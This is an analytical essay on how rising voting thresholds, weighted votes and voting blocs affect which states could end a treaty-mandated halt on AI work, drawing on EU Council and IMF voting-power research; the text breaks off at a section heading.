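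Opponents need to defeat only one of the two majorities. Any thirteen states can block, however small, because they leave only fourteen in favour. A group with more than 35 per cent of the population can also block. Adding a second threshold can therefore create new blocking groups but never removes an existing one. If the ten-state council above also required six states to support a renewal, A would keep its veto at 80 per cent, and any five states could also block.

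Amendments to the IMF's Articles need acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes. The United States alone can block an amendment through its share of the votes. Any 77 members can also block one by number, even the smallest 77, which together have less than 4 per cent of the votes.

The EU also has a rule that makes blocking harder. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so a proposal that 24 or more states support passes even if they represent less than 65 per cent of the population. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026), the journal version of their study, gives population shares of 18.59 per cent for Germany, 15.16 for France, 13.32 for Italy, 10.60 for Spain and 8.41 for Poland. Germany and France together have 33.75 per cent, just short of what they need to block. With Italy they have 47 per cent, but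 the four-state rule prevents the three from blocking alone. They can block if Malta, with 0.12 per cent of the population, joins them.

The rule removes only 21 blocking groups, each made up of three states. Germany belongs to 19 of them, and 14 consist of Germany, France and one other country. At least 67 million other combinations of states can block, so Petróczy and Csató leave the rule out of their calculations, as other researchers usually do. The rule makes almost no difference to a measure of power that averages over every possible combination. But a real dispute may well set the largest governments against the rest, and the rule could then determine the outcome.

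The four-state rule would have more effect if the thresholds rose. The next table applies Ackerman's schedule to both conditions at once, using the same population shares.

| Renewal threshold (states and population) | Fewest states that can block by number alone | Fewest that can block by population, without the four-state rule | Blocking number with the four-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 14 | 4 | 4 |
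| 60 per cent | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| 70 per cent | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 80 per cent | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Without the rule, Germany and France could together end a measure from the 70 per cent renewal onwards. At 80 per cent, Germany could do so with any one of fourteen other countries, the smallest being Bulgaria. Petróczy and Csató note that Germany would have a veto once the population threshold reached 82 per cent. With the rule, the blocking number stays at four throughout, although more groups of four can block at each step.

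### Moving the EU's thresholds

Petróczy and Csató tested the effect of changing the EU's two thresholds, varying the population threshold from 51 to 80 per cent and the number of states required from eleven to twenty. For each combination, they calculated the proportion of all possible yes/no divisions of the 27 states in which a proposal would pass, and each state's Shapley–Shubik index. If the states join a proposal one by one in a random order, a state's index is the chance that the proposal first has enough support when that state joins.

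Under the current rule, a proposal passes in 13.2 per cent of divisions. This proportion falls if the population threshold is raised above 68 per cent or the number of states required is raised to seventeen or more, whatever the other threshold within the range tested. In 2023, a working group of French and German experts proposed setting both thresholds at 60 per cent. This would lower the population threshold by five points but raise the number of states required from fifteen to seventeen, so proposals would pass in only 8.4 per cent of divisions. Small states would gain power because any eleven of them could block a proposal, instead of thirteen, while a group relying on population would need more than 40 per cent of the population instead of 35.

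The two thresholds generally favour different states. Germany almost always gains from a higher population threshold and a lower required number of states, while Malta gains from the opposite. Romania and the Netherlands, with about 4 per cent of the population each, are hardly affected by either. With the required number of states kept at fifteen, Poland's index rises, levels off, rises again and then falls as the population threshold goes up. Petróczy and Csató suggest that this is because no other country is close to Poland in size, which makes it hard to replace in a coalition, but they leave the full explanation to later work. A government of middling size can't assume that a higher threshold will help it, even if it expects to be in the minority.

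Raising both thresholds together leaves relative power almost unchanged. The table shows the current rule and four of the alternatives that Petróczy and Csató found would reduce any one state's power the least. The last column is calculated from their population shares.

| Population threshold | States required | Divisions in which a proposal passes | Largest relative loss for any state, compared with the current rule | Fewest states that can block by population, without the four-state rule |
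|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | 3.20% (Germany) | 3 |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | 1.98% (Spain) | 3 |
| 65% (current) | 15 | 13.2% | none | 3 |
| 67% | 16 | 8.8% | 3.21% (Romania) | 2 |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% | 3.19% (Austria) | 2 |

The five rows could serve as a threshold schedule, although Petróczy and Csató were looking for reforms that governments might accept. If every division were equally likely, a measure would become about seven times harder to renew between the first row and the last. The states' shares of power would barely change. Governments that worry about losing influence relative to their neighbours might therefore accept such a schedule more readily than one that raised a single threshold.

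However, a drafter who looks only at the index could miss the change that matters most. The index measures how power is divided among the states and always adds up to 100 per cent. Raising the threshold to 67 per cent lets Germany and France block as a pair if there is no four-state rule, yet no state loses more than about 3 per cent on the index.

### Votes weighted by computing capacity

A treaty on AI could weight votes by each state's share of the world's AI computing capacity, as the IMF weights them by financial contribution. States with the most to lose from a halt would then have the most say. To see how this would affect a threshold schedule, suppose that state X has 75 per cent of the capacity held by the Council's fifteen members, state Y has 15 per cent, and the other thirteen share the remaining 10 per cent equally.

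X can carry any vote alone at thresholds up to and including 75 per cent. At 80 per cent it needs five more percentage points, which it can get from Y or from seven of the thirteen small states. If X supports a halt, the other fourteen members therefore cannot end it at any of the first three renewals, even if they are unanimous. They can end it at the fourth, but only if Y and at least seven of the small states refuse to vote yes.

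X has more than half the votes, so it can end the halt at the first renewal. The rising thresholds would not affect this veto, only whether X could keep a halt in force when everyone else opposes it. A schedule meant to protect minorities would therefore not help them until its last step.

The same test works for any measured share *s*. A state can carry a renewal alone if *s* is at least as large as the threshold *q*, and it has a veto if *s* is greater than 1 − *q*. A state with 40 per cent of the capacity would gain a veto when the threshold rose above 60 per cent. One with 25 per cent would gain it when the threshold rose above 75 per cent, which happens at the 80 per cent renewal in Ackerman's schedule. Any state with more than half would have a veto at every renewal.

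Weights based on square roots would reduce X's lead. Petróczy and Csató's earlier version mentions research by Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2006) on giving EU countries votes in proportion to the square root of their population. If votes in the example were based on the square root of computing capacity, X would have 36.2 per cent of them, Y 16.2, and each of the other thirteen about 3.7. X could no longer carry any renewal alone, and at a majority or 60 per cent it would need Y, or several small states, to block one. But it would have a veto from the third renewal, when the threshold reaches 70 per cent, and would keep it at 80 per cent.

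Either set of weights would also need updating as states build data centres. The EU updates its population figures every year, and even its largest countries' shares change slowly. A state could increase its share of computing capacity much faster by building data centres, and it would gain votes for doing so under a treaty meant to restrain their use. The treaty would have to specify whether to count capacity by where the machines are or by who owns them. If it counted by location, a company that moved its machines abroad would shift votes from one state to another, perhaps enough to create or remove a veto between one renewal and the next.

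Combining capacity with a count of states would solve only part of the problem. If each renewal also needed the support of eight of the fifteen governments, X could not keep a halt in force without seven others. Any eight states could then end the halt at the first renewal by refusing their support, but X, with 75 per cent of the votes, could still end it alone.

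## Calculating voting power as the threshold rises

The blocking number is the size of the smallest group that can end a measure, but it does not show how often a particular government's vote would matter. To calculate that, researchers list every way a council could divide and count the cases in which one member's vote decides the result. The choice of a measure of power matters a great deal as the threshold rises, because some measures go up when a state gains a veto and others go down.

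A *division* is a complete list of which members vote yes and which do not. A council of *n* members can divide in 2^*n* ways, which comes to 32,768 for fifteen members. A member has a *swing* when the others have split in such a way that the proposal passes if this member votes yes and fails if it does not. If *w* is the number of divisions in which a proposal passes and *s* is the number of swings a member has, four measures follow:

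- power to act = *w* / 2^*n*
- Penrose–Banzhaf measure = *s* / 2^(*n* − 1)
- power to prevent = *s* / *w*
- power to initiate = *s* / (2^*n* − *w*)

The *power to act* applies to the council as a whole. It is the share of all divisions in which a proposal passes. The other three measures apply to individual members. The *Penrose–Banzhaf measure*, which Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf devised independently, is the share of the other members' possible divisions in which the member's vote decides the outcome. The *power to prevent* is the share of passing divisions that a member could make fail by switching to no, and the *power to initiate* is the share of failing divisions that it could make pass by switching to yes. The sociologist Coleman (1968) introduced all of these except the Penrose–Banzhaf measure in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*.

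### Fifteen equal members

In the running example, the fourth renewal needs twelve yes votes out of fifteen. There are 455 ways to choose twelve supporters, 105 to choose thirteen, 15 to choose fourteen and one to choose all fifteen. The renewal therefore passes in 576 of the 32,768 possible divisions, so the Council's power to act is 0.018.

A member has a swing when exactly eleven of the other fourteen vote yes, which can happen in 364 ways. The renewal passes in 576 divisions, so the member's power to prevent is 364 / 576, or 0.63. The renewal fails in 32,192 divisions, so the member's power to initiate is 364 / 32,192, or 0.011. The next table gives both figures for each step of the schedule.

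| Yes votes needed | Divisions that pass | Power to act | Swings per member | Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (majority) | 16,384 | 0.50 | 3,432 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 9 (60 per cent) | 9,949 | 0.30 | 3,003 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 11 (70 per cent) | 1,941 | 0.059 | 1,001 | 0.061 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 12 (80 per cent) | 576 | 0.018 | 364 | 0.022 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

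At a simple majority, each member's ability to defeat a proposal (its power to prevent) equals its ability to rescue one (its power to initiate). By the fourth renewal, its power to prevent is 56 times its power to initiate. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller number, so it falls by about nine-tenths even though each member's power to prevent triples. To find out who could end a halt, an analyst should use the power to prevent.

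A power to prevent of 0.63 means that a state could end the halt by changing its vote in 63 per cent of the possible divisions in which the renewal passes, with every division counted equally. Most of these divisions are close. In 455 of the 576, exactly three members refuse, and any supporter could become the fourth and block the renewal. The figure does not show how often one state could end the halt in practice. If all fifteen governments favoured the halt, for example, none could end it alone.

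Coleman found that the UN Security Council's own rules had nearly immobilised it, and that enlarging it reduced its power to act even more. The formula gives 0.028 for the original Council, where a resolution needed seven votes out of eleven, and 0.026 for the present one, where it needs nine out of fifteen. Both figures count a resolution as passed only if all five permanent members vote yes. With an 80 per cent threshold, the fifteen-seat Council in the running example would have less power to act than either version of the Security Council, although none of its members would have a veto.

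### The ten-state council

With weighted votes, a member's swings depend on the size of its vote as well as on the threshold. In the ten-state council from the previous section, A has 30 per cent of the votes, B has 15, C, D and E have 10 each, and five small states have 5 each. This council has 1,024 possible divisions, few enough to list in a spreadsheet.

| Renewal threshold | Power to act | Power to prevent: A | B | C, D or E | Each small state | A's swings for each swing of a small state | A's share of all swings |
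|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 8.8 | 39% |
| 60 per cent | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 8.2 | 37% |
| 70 per cent | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 80 per cent | 0.09 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 3.4 | 20% |

A member whose power to prevent is exactly 1 has a veto, because it could defeat every proposal that would otherwise pass. State A has a veto at 80 per cent and comes very close at 70, where it could defeat all but two of the 219 divisions that pass. In those two, all nine other states vote yes. State B has no veto at 80 per cent, but without its votes a renewal needs A, C, D, E and at least four of the five small states.

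The last column gives the *normalised Banzhaf index*, which divides each member's swings by the total for all members. Analysts often use it to compare states because the shares add up to 100 per cent, but it would be misleading here. A's share halves over the four renewals, which makes power appear more equal even as A gains the ability to end the measure alone.

This happens because A, once it has a veto, has a swing in every division that passes and cannot have more. At a majority threshold, 469 divisions pass and A has a swing in 379 of them. At 80 per cent, only 88 pass, and A has a swing in all of them. Those 88 divisions also have few votes to spare, and a small state's 5 per cent is now necessary in 26 of them. A's power to prevent has reached its maximum while everyone else's is still rising. In an index that divides up a fixed total, the others' gains therefore appear as a loss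 for A.

A does lose power to get proposals passed as the threshold rises. By switching its vote to yes, it could rescue 68 per cent of failing proposals under a majority threshold, but only 9 per cent under an 80 per cent threshold. Its Penrose–Banzhaf measure therefore falls from 0.74 to 0.17. This loss matters to a government that wants to start or maintain a halt, but not to one that wants the halt to end.

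*Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) notes that, in general, every member's normalised index approaches 1/*n* as the threshold approaches 100 per cent, however the members share the votes. In the ten-state council that would be 10 per cent each. Under unanimity, A and the smallest state are equally powerful because each has a veto, but a state that has a veto at 80 per cent has it while most of the others still lack one.

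The index does not change smoothly as the threshold rises from a majority to unanimity. Boratyn and colleagues plotted it for a six-member council with fixed votes and describe its relationship to the threshold as "highly erratic". In *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*, Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014) found that even small differences in votes can matter at particular thresholds. They assigned votes at random, which gave members nearly equal numbers, and measured power with the Shapley–Shubik index (described in the previous section). At most thresholds the members had almost identical power, but when the threshold was a small whole multiple of the average vote, the weakest member's expected power was only about half the strongest member's.

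The same mechanism could affect a fifteen-member council that weights votes by a quantity that is nearly equal across members. An 80 per cent threshold equals exactly twelve average votes, so twelve states with slightly above-average weights could meet it, but twelve with slightly below-average weights would fall just short. Lowering the threshold to 78 per cent would remove this unintended advantage, because any twelve states could then carry the renewal and no eleven could, provided the differences in weight were small enough.

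### How the measures treat a veto

The problem with the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is greatest under unanimity. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, point out that each member then scores only 1 / 2^(*n* − 1). In a council of fifteen, that is 1 in 16,384, although every member could block any decision. The low score is correct by the measure's definition, because a member's vote decides the result only if all fourteen others vote yes, which is one of the 16,384 ways they could vote.

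Abizadeh and Vetta see such a low score as a reason to doubt the measure. They propose five conditions that a measure of power should satisfy when some members have vetoes. Two of these set a minimum for a veto holder in any group that can pass a proposal by itself, which is a dictator's power divided by the size of the group. In a council of fifteen that requires unanimity, the minimum is one-fifteenth of a dictator's power. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure falls far below this, while the Shapley–Shubik index meets it exactly.

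The Penrose–Banzhaf measure also fails two further conditions, which concern members who combine their votes. The Shapley–Shubik index fails the stricter of the two. Under the fifth condition, adding a new member with a veto should not change the existing members' relative power to pass a proposal or, in the mirror-image case, to defeat one. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure meets this condition, but the Shapley–Shubik index does not.

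Only their own Recursive Measure satisfies all five. It gives partial credit to members who contribute to a result without deciding it. Suppose five of fifteen governments refuse to renew a halt that needs twelve votes. None of them has a swing, because the renewal would still fail if any one of them switched to yes. The Recursive Measure is calculated by supposing that one of the five, chosen at random, does switch. The remaining four would then each have a swing. Each of the five has a four-in-five chance of being among them, so each scores 0.8 for that division.

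This is a sensible way to describe shared responsibility for blocking. The measure meets every condition, but that is weaker evidence for it because Abizadeh and Vetta chose the conditions as well as inventing the measure. They reject an older condition, the "blocker's share postulate", which both their measure and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure would fail. They argue that it concerns the price of a vote rather than its power. They also revised the condition on adding a veto holder to suit measures that give partial credit. A treaty drafter can avoid much of the dispute by measuring the power to prevent, which equals 1 for every veto holder and is lower for everyone else.

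### A 27-member council with power held constant

In the ten-state council, raising the threshold changes both how easily the council can act and how power is distributed among its members. Leech and Machover (2002), in *Qualified Majority Voting*, separated the two effects in a model of the then-planned 27-member EU Council, using every whole-number threshold from 51 to 99 per cent of the votes. At each threshold, they recalculated the members' votes so that every country's normalised index stayed proportional to the square root of its population.

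Power to act fell from 0.466 at a threshold of 51 per cent to 0.197 at 60, 0.046 at 70 and 0.019 at 75. From 78 per cent onwards it stayed at about 0.015. The power to prevent rose. Germany's share of all swings was fixed at 9.54 per cent, so its power to prevent can be calculated from the published totals as 0.36 at 51 per cent, 0.58 at 60 and 0.85 at 70. It then levelled off at 1, meaning that Germany had a veto.

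The levelling-off begins at about 76 per cent. Germany's share of the votes stays near 10 per cent up to that point, then climbs steadily towards 100. Every other country's share shrinks towards zero. Leech and Machover called this abrupt change surprising and left its explanation as an open problem.

Germany's veto accounts for much of it. Once a state has a veto, every passing group includes it, so adding the same number of votes to that state and to the threshold doesn't change which groups can pass a renewal. In the ten-state council at 80 per cent, a renewal needs A's 30 votes plus 50 of the other 70. If the treaty gave A another 100 votes and raised the threshold by 100, a renewal would need A's 130 votes plus the same 50 of the other 70. The threshold would now be 90 per cent and A's share 65 per cent, but the same groups could pass a renewal. Leech and Machover's method required Germany's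 relative power to stay the same, and above 78 per cent this could be achieved by raising Germany's votes and the threshold together, without changing which groups could pass a proposal.

Raising a threshold beyond 76 per cent can still reduce a council's power to act, because a treaty would normally fix the votes or the formula behind them and would not recalculate them for each renewal. Leech and Machover found that, with votes fixed at the numbers in the EU's Treaty of Nice, power to act kept falling towards its value under unanimity, about one in 134 million. Below 75 per cent, fixed and recalculated votes gave similar results.

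Leech and Machover's study also shows a drawback of higher thresholds that the four measures leave out. A council can pass a proposal that most of the people it represents oppose, or fail to pass one that most of them support. Leech and Machover estimated the average size of the majority that such results would override, counting it as zero when the result matched majority opinion. This average more than quadrupled as the threshold rose from 51 to 77 per cent, because a higher threshold lets governments representing a minority of people block proposals more often.

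### Real votes are not coin tosses

All these calculations give every possible division of votes equal weight, which assumes that each government is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. No council votes this way. The Security Council has adopted more than 2,000 resolutions even though its power to act is below 0.03, in part because sponsors seldom call a vote on a text they expect to fail.

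The economist Max Albert argued in 2003 that the assumption disqualifies the approach as political science. Kleinowski's *Elephant in the Room* (2024) summarises other critics. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that the indices ignore governments' preferences, and so overstate the power of governments with extreme positions and understate that of governments in the centre. Brian Barry argued that the indices measure luck, meaning the chance that a member's wishes match those of enough others.

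In *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, Leech (2003) replied that Albert had confused describing what a voting rule permits with predicting how particular governments will use it. Leech quoted the inventors of the main indices to show that they had drawn this distinction from the start. Coleman, for example, wrote that his measures described formal power under a constitution and could not predict behaviour without information about the members. Leech also argued that behaviour is a poor basis for allocating votes. Under such a system, France might receive fewer votes because it often sides with Germany, and nobody would know how many to give a new member.

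Some findings do not depend on treating votes as coin tosses. In 2003 eight countries shared one director on the IMF's Executive Board. Leech calculated that if they settled their position by a simple majority of their combined votes, Spain, Mexico and Venezuela would have equal power and the other five would have none. Any two of the three could form a majority, but one of them with all five others could not. Statements about vetoes and blocking numbers do not depend on that assumption either, because they describe what a rule makes possible.

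A number such as 0.63 is less secure because it depends on how much weight is given to each possible division of the members into yes and no votes. Leech argued that the count needs no theory of probability, only the fact that each member is free to vote either way, but counting each division once is still a choice to weight them equally. The Shapley–Shubik index weights them differently and produces different results from the same rule.

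Leech and Machover offered a more practical defence. They considered a person who will gain €1 million if a council passes a proposal and lose €1 million if it does not, and who knows the voting rule but nothing about the members. If one member offers to sell its vote, the most this person should pay is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure multiplied by €1 million. In the fifteen-seat Council, that is about €209,000 at a majority and €22,000 at 80 per cent. They argued that anyone naming a price must assume something about the other votes, and that without any information the only reasonable assumption is that every division is equally likely.

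Now suppose the buyer knows that a renewal has enough votes to pass, but not whose votes they are. The buyer would gain €1 million if the renewal failed and lose €1 million if it passed. A member's promise to vote no is then worth up to twice the member's power to prevent, multiplied by €1 million, or €420,000 at a majority and €1.26 million at 80 per cent. The value of a vote rises with the threshold, whereas it falls when the buyer lacks this information. A treaty drafter's position is closer to that of the informed buyer, since governments would probably not introduce a halt on AI work unless many of them supported it.

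Kleinowski tried to replace the coin-toss assumption with a more realistic one. For the present EU Council, he excluded divisions in which more than two large states oppose a proposal or fewer than 55 per cent of states support it, reasoning that the European Commission would rarely propose anything so unpopular. No country's power to prevent changed by more than 2.12 per cent, but the power to initiate changed greatly, becoming much higher for the seven most populous countries.

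This is a weaker test of the power to prevent than it appears, because that measure depends only on divisions in which the proposal passes. Under the EU's double majority, there are 17.7 million such divisions, and Kleinowski excluded only 886 of them. In nearly all the divisions he excluded, the proposal already fails. He still gave each remaining division the same weight. He also argues that the power to prevent does not fully capture blocking power. It measures how much harder it is to build a majority without a given state, but a government planning to block also needs to know which partners it could find.

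### The chance that a halt survives

A forecast requires an estimate of how likely each government is to vote yes. Suppose each of the fifteen supports a renewal with probability 0.8, independently of the others and of its own earlier votes. A renewal then passes if it gets at least eight, nine, eleven or twelve yes votes, depending on the threshold, and a spreadsheet's binomial function can calculate the chance of that. The next table gives the results for probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

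| Each state's chance of voting yes | First renewal (8 votes) | Second (9) | Third (11) | Fourth (12) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The halt has slightly more than an even chance of surviving all four renewals with a probability of 0.8, but about a one in 6,300 chance under the coin-toss assumption. This difference is why the power to act should not be read as a forecast.

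Small changes in support have large effects at the higher thresholds. Although average support of 70 per cent would be a comfortable majority in most councils, it gives the halt only about a one-in-eight chance of passing all four votes. Every later renewal also needs twelve votes. If each member votes in favour with a probability of 0.8, the chance that a halt renewed every thirty days is still in force after 360 days is about 2.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if a simple majority were enough each time.

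The same method can be used to calculate how much one government's opposition lowers the chance of renewal. If one of the fifteen governments is certain to vote no and each of the others still votes yes with probability 0.8, the chance of passing the first renewal falls only from 99.6 to 98.8 per cent. At the fourth renewal, it falls from 65 to 45 per cent.

The power to prevent, meaning the chance that a given member could have defeated a renewal that passed, can be recalculated in the same way. With a 0.8 probability of support, it is 0.007 at the first renewal, 0.03 at the second, 0.16 at the third and 0.31 at the fourth. The coin-toss figures were 0.21, 0.30, 0.52 and 0.63. The power to prevent is lower at every renewal when support is high, but it rises in both cases, about fortyfold over the schedule with high support and threefold with coin-toss voting.

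The forecast's weakest assumption is that votes are independent. A government that supported the halt last month will probably support it this month. If no government ever changed its vote, a halt with the twelve votes needed for the fourth renewal would also pass the first three, and the chance of surviving all four would be 0.65 instead of 0.53. Governments also follow one another's votes, which can raise or lower the chance by much more.

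## What changes when states vote in blocs

The calculations so far treat every state as a separate voter, but states often form *blocs*, groups that agree on a common position and cast all their votes the same way. To account for a bloc, an analyst replaces its members with a single voter that holds all their votes, then repeats the calculations.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, calculate the voting power of a bloc in the six-member EU Council of 1958. A bloc of France, Germany and Belgium would have held ten of the seventeen votes. Its Penrose–Banzhaf measure would have been 0.75, less than the 0.81 total of the three states' separate scores. Those scores are probabilities calculated for states that vote independently, so adding them does not give the power of a bloc.

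When four states vote as a bloc, the fifteen-seat Council in the running example has twelve voters, one with four votes and eleven with one each. There are 4,096 ways for them to vote yes or no. The fourth renewal needs twelve yes votes, so the halt continues only if the bloc and at least eight of the other eleven states vote yes, which happens in 232 of those combinations. The next table compares this Council with one of fifteen independent states.

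| Yes votes needed | Council's power to act: no bloc | With the bloc | Bloc's power to prevent | Each other state's power to prevent: no bloc | With the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (majority) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 9 (60 per cent) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 11 (70 per cent) | 0.059 | 0.14 | 0.996 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 12 (80 per cent) | 0.018 | 0.057 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

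By the fourth renewal the bloc has a veto, yet the Council's power to act is about three times what it was without the bloc. At this threshold, a renewal fails if more than three states in the whole Council refuse. Four states that vote independently and at random all vote yes only one time in sixteen. They usually split, which uses up much of the margin of three refusals. The same four states voting as a bloc all vote yes half the time.

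This advantage disappears when most governments support the halt. Suppose each independent state votes yes with a given probability, as in the previous section's forecast, and the bloc votes yes as a unit with the same probability. At the fourth renewal, the bloc raises the chance of passing from 30 to 40 per cent at a probability of 0.7, and from 65 to 67 per cent at 0.8, but lowers it from 94 to 88 per cent at 0.9. A bloc makes lopsided results more likely in both directions, which helps a measure that would otherwise fall short and endangers one that would otherwise pass easily. At a probability of 0.8, for example, the bloc raises the risk of losing the first renewal from 0.4 to 3.2 per cent.

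### Which groups gain a veto, and when

The five permanent members, voting together, can block any renewal from the 70 per cent one onwards, and any four of them can block the renewal at 80 per cent. At the first two renewals, the ten elected members can outvote all five.

The five permanent members are unlikely to vote as a bloc. Russia and China supported the IAEA's resolution on Iran in February 2006 but opposed the one in June 2025. The United States vetoed Security Council drafts on Gaza in November 2024 and June 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia's *UN voting patterns reflect the changing geopolitical landscape*. A permanent member needs to use its veto only when enough other members support a draft for it to pass. Smaller blocs are more plausible. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could block the fourth renewal with one elected member, while Russia and China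 would need two.

Suppose instead that the Council divides by technology, with four frontier-AI states and eleven members that have no frontier developers. At the 80 per cent threshold, the four frontier-AI states can end the halt, but so can any of the 330 possible groups of four among the other eleven. The eleven could also carry any of the first three renewals without the frontier-AI states, although at 70 per cent they would have to be unanimous.

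The two vetoes would have different consequences. If four states without frontier developers ended the halt, perhaps because they had not received what they wanted in return for their votes, the frontier-AI states could still keep their own developers idle under national law, and the halt would continue in practice for as long as all of them did so. If the frontier-AI states ended it, the other eleven could not do the same, because the work they wanted to stop would be happening in other countries.

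If both groups organise into blocs of four, leaving seven independent states, each bloc has a veto at the fourth renewal. If the blocs vote independently of each other, the Council's power to act is 0.125, higher than with one bloc or none. If they always take opposite sides, no renewal can pass at 80 per cent, because one bloc and all seven independent states have only eleven votes. The halt could still pass the first three renewals.

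### When a bloc pays its members

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, distinguish two ways a bloc can form. In an annexation, one voter takes over the votes of others and uses them for its own ends, as a shareholder does by buying more shares. This increases the annexing voter's power unless the extra votes could never have affected a result. In an alliance, the members join voluntarily and keep their separate interests, so they need an internal rule for deciding how the bloc votes. Felsenthal and Machover call an alliance *expedient* if some internal rule would give every member more influence over the final result than it had alone.

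A member's power in the council provably equals its power inside the bloc multiplied by the bloc's power in the council, all on the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. Suppose the bloc of four in the running example votes yes only if at least three of its members want to. A member decides the bloc's vote when exactly two of the other three favour yes, which happens in three of their eight possible divisions, so its internal power is 3/8. The bloc's power is 0.77 under the majority threshold at the first renewal and 0.11 under the 80 per cent threshold at the fourth. Each member therefore has a power of 0.29 at the first renewal, compared with 0.21 if it voted alone, and 0.042 at the fourth, compared with 0.022. Joining the bloc increases a member's power at every renewal, and the proportional gain is largest at the last.

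Two states can never both gain power, in this sense, by forming an alliance. The power of a two-member bloc is the sum of its members' separate powers. If they decide jointly, each gets half of that sum, so at least one of them gains nothing. If one decides for both, the other has no power.

Three or more states can all benefit from forming a bloc only if a suitable internal voting rule exists. Garrett and Tsebelis had asked why Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece would vote as a bloc in the fifteen-member EU Council if doing so cut their combined share of power from about 0.32 to 0.25. Felsenthal and Machover replied that a government should care about its own influence on decisions rather than the group's share of total power. If the four decided the bloc's vote by majority, each would have a power of 0.133, more than Italy's 0.113 alone and over twice what Portugal or Greece had. Germany,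 the Netherlands and Luxembourg, however, would have slightly more power as a bloc than the sum of their separate scores, but no internal rule would leave all three at least as well off as before.

An alliance can also help states that stay outside it. In *Further Reflections on the Expediency and Stability of Alliances* (2006), Felsenthal and Machover describe a council of five equal members that needs four votes, where each member has a power of 1/4. If three of them form an alliance and decide by majority, each ally's power rises to 3/8 while the two outsiders keep their 1/4. In the fifteen-seat Council at 80 per cent, the outsiders gain if the bloc of four needs three of its members in favour to vote yes. The score of each of the other eleven states then rises from 0.022 to 0.037, because renewals more often come within one vote of passing.

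The EU Council of 1958, in which Luxembourg had no power, may be a historical example. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had decided their position by majority and voted together, Luxembourg's power would have risen from zero to 3/16, the same as each of its partners, whose power would not have changed. Felsenthal and Machover credit Simon Hix with suggesting that Luxembourg accepted its useless vote because the three countries had such an understanding, but they offer no evidence that one existed.

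An alliance that gains power may still break up. When a council decides by simple majority, outsiders can retaliate by forming their own alliance, or members of a large alliance can expel those they do not need. For fifteen equal members, Felsenthal and Machover's theorem implies that only an alliance of eight or nine is stable, and an alliance of that size would control every decision. The theorem does not cover thresholds of 60 to 80 per cent. Under unanimity, outsiders gain more from an alliance than its members do, which tempts members to leave.

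There is only weak evidence that governments or parties weigh their voting power when deciding whether to form a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover re-examined 77 governing coalitions in national legislatures and found that only seven left every member at least as powerful as it would have been without a coalition. They concluded that calculations of voting power play no significant role in forming governments. They thought voting power might matter more in international organisations, where states do not have to form alliances, but alliances there are often tacit and hard to detect.

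### Control from inside a bloc

A bloc of four can end the halt at the fourth renewal, but fewer than four governments may control the bloc. The number depends on how the bloc decides, especially on what it does when its members disagree. The table assumes that all four follow the bloc's decision. Its second column gives the smallest number of members that can end the halt without outside help.

| How the bloc votes at the 80 per cent renewal | Members needed to end the halt | Each member's Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Each member's power to prevent | Council's power to act |
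|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 4 | 0.022 | 0.63 | 0.018 |
| Yes only if all four agree | 1 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Yes if at least three agree | 2 | 0.042 | 0.60 | 0.035 |
| Yes if at least two agree | 3 | 0.042 | 0.27 | 0.078 |

A statement that the four-member bloc "needs three to agree" is ambiguous. If the bloc votes yes only when three members agree to, two members can end a halt that thirteen of the fifteen governments support. If it votes yes unless three members object, it takes three to end the halt. It also takes three if the bloc binds its members only when three agree on either position, and lets them vote as they like when they are split two against two. If it binds them only when all four agree, the bloc changes nothing.

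If four states form an alliance that votes yes only when all of them agree, each member's Penrose–Banzhaf score falls from 0.022 to 0.014, so joining is disadvantageous by that measure. But the same rule gives each member a veto over the whole Council. A government that expects to want the halt ended could have good reason to join, which Felsenthal and Machover's test would not capture.

The same limitation applies to the result that two-member alliances never benefit their members. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will vote to renew unless both do. At the fourth renewal, each state's Penrose–Banzhaf score stays at 0.022, but its power to prevent rises from 0.63 to 0.87. Either could now end the halt with refusals from two states outside the alliance instead of three, because its partner would also have to refuse.

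Felsenthal and Machover's multiplication works for a single bloc among independent states, but it can fail when there are several blocs. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024) shows this for votes within votes that require more than a majority. Suppose each of the two blocs of four votes yes only if at least three members agree. Multiplying as before, which assumes the other bloc is equally likely to vote yes or no, gives each member a power of 0.094 at the fourth renewal. The correct figure is 0.059, because the other bloc's rule produces a yes in only five of sixteen possible divisions. To avoid the error, an analyst can list every combination of votes by the fifteen states and apply each bloc's rule before counting.

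### How far real groups vote together

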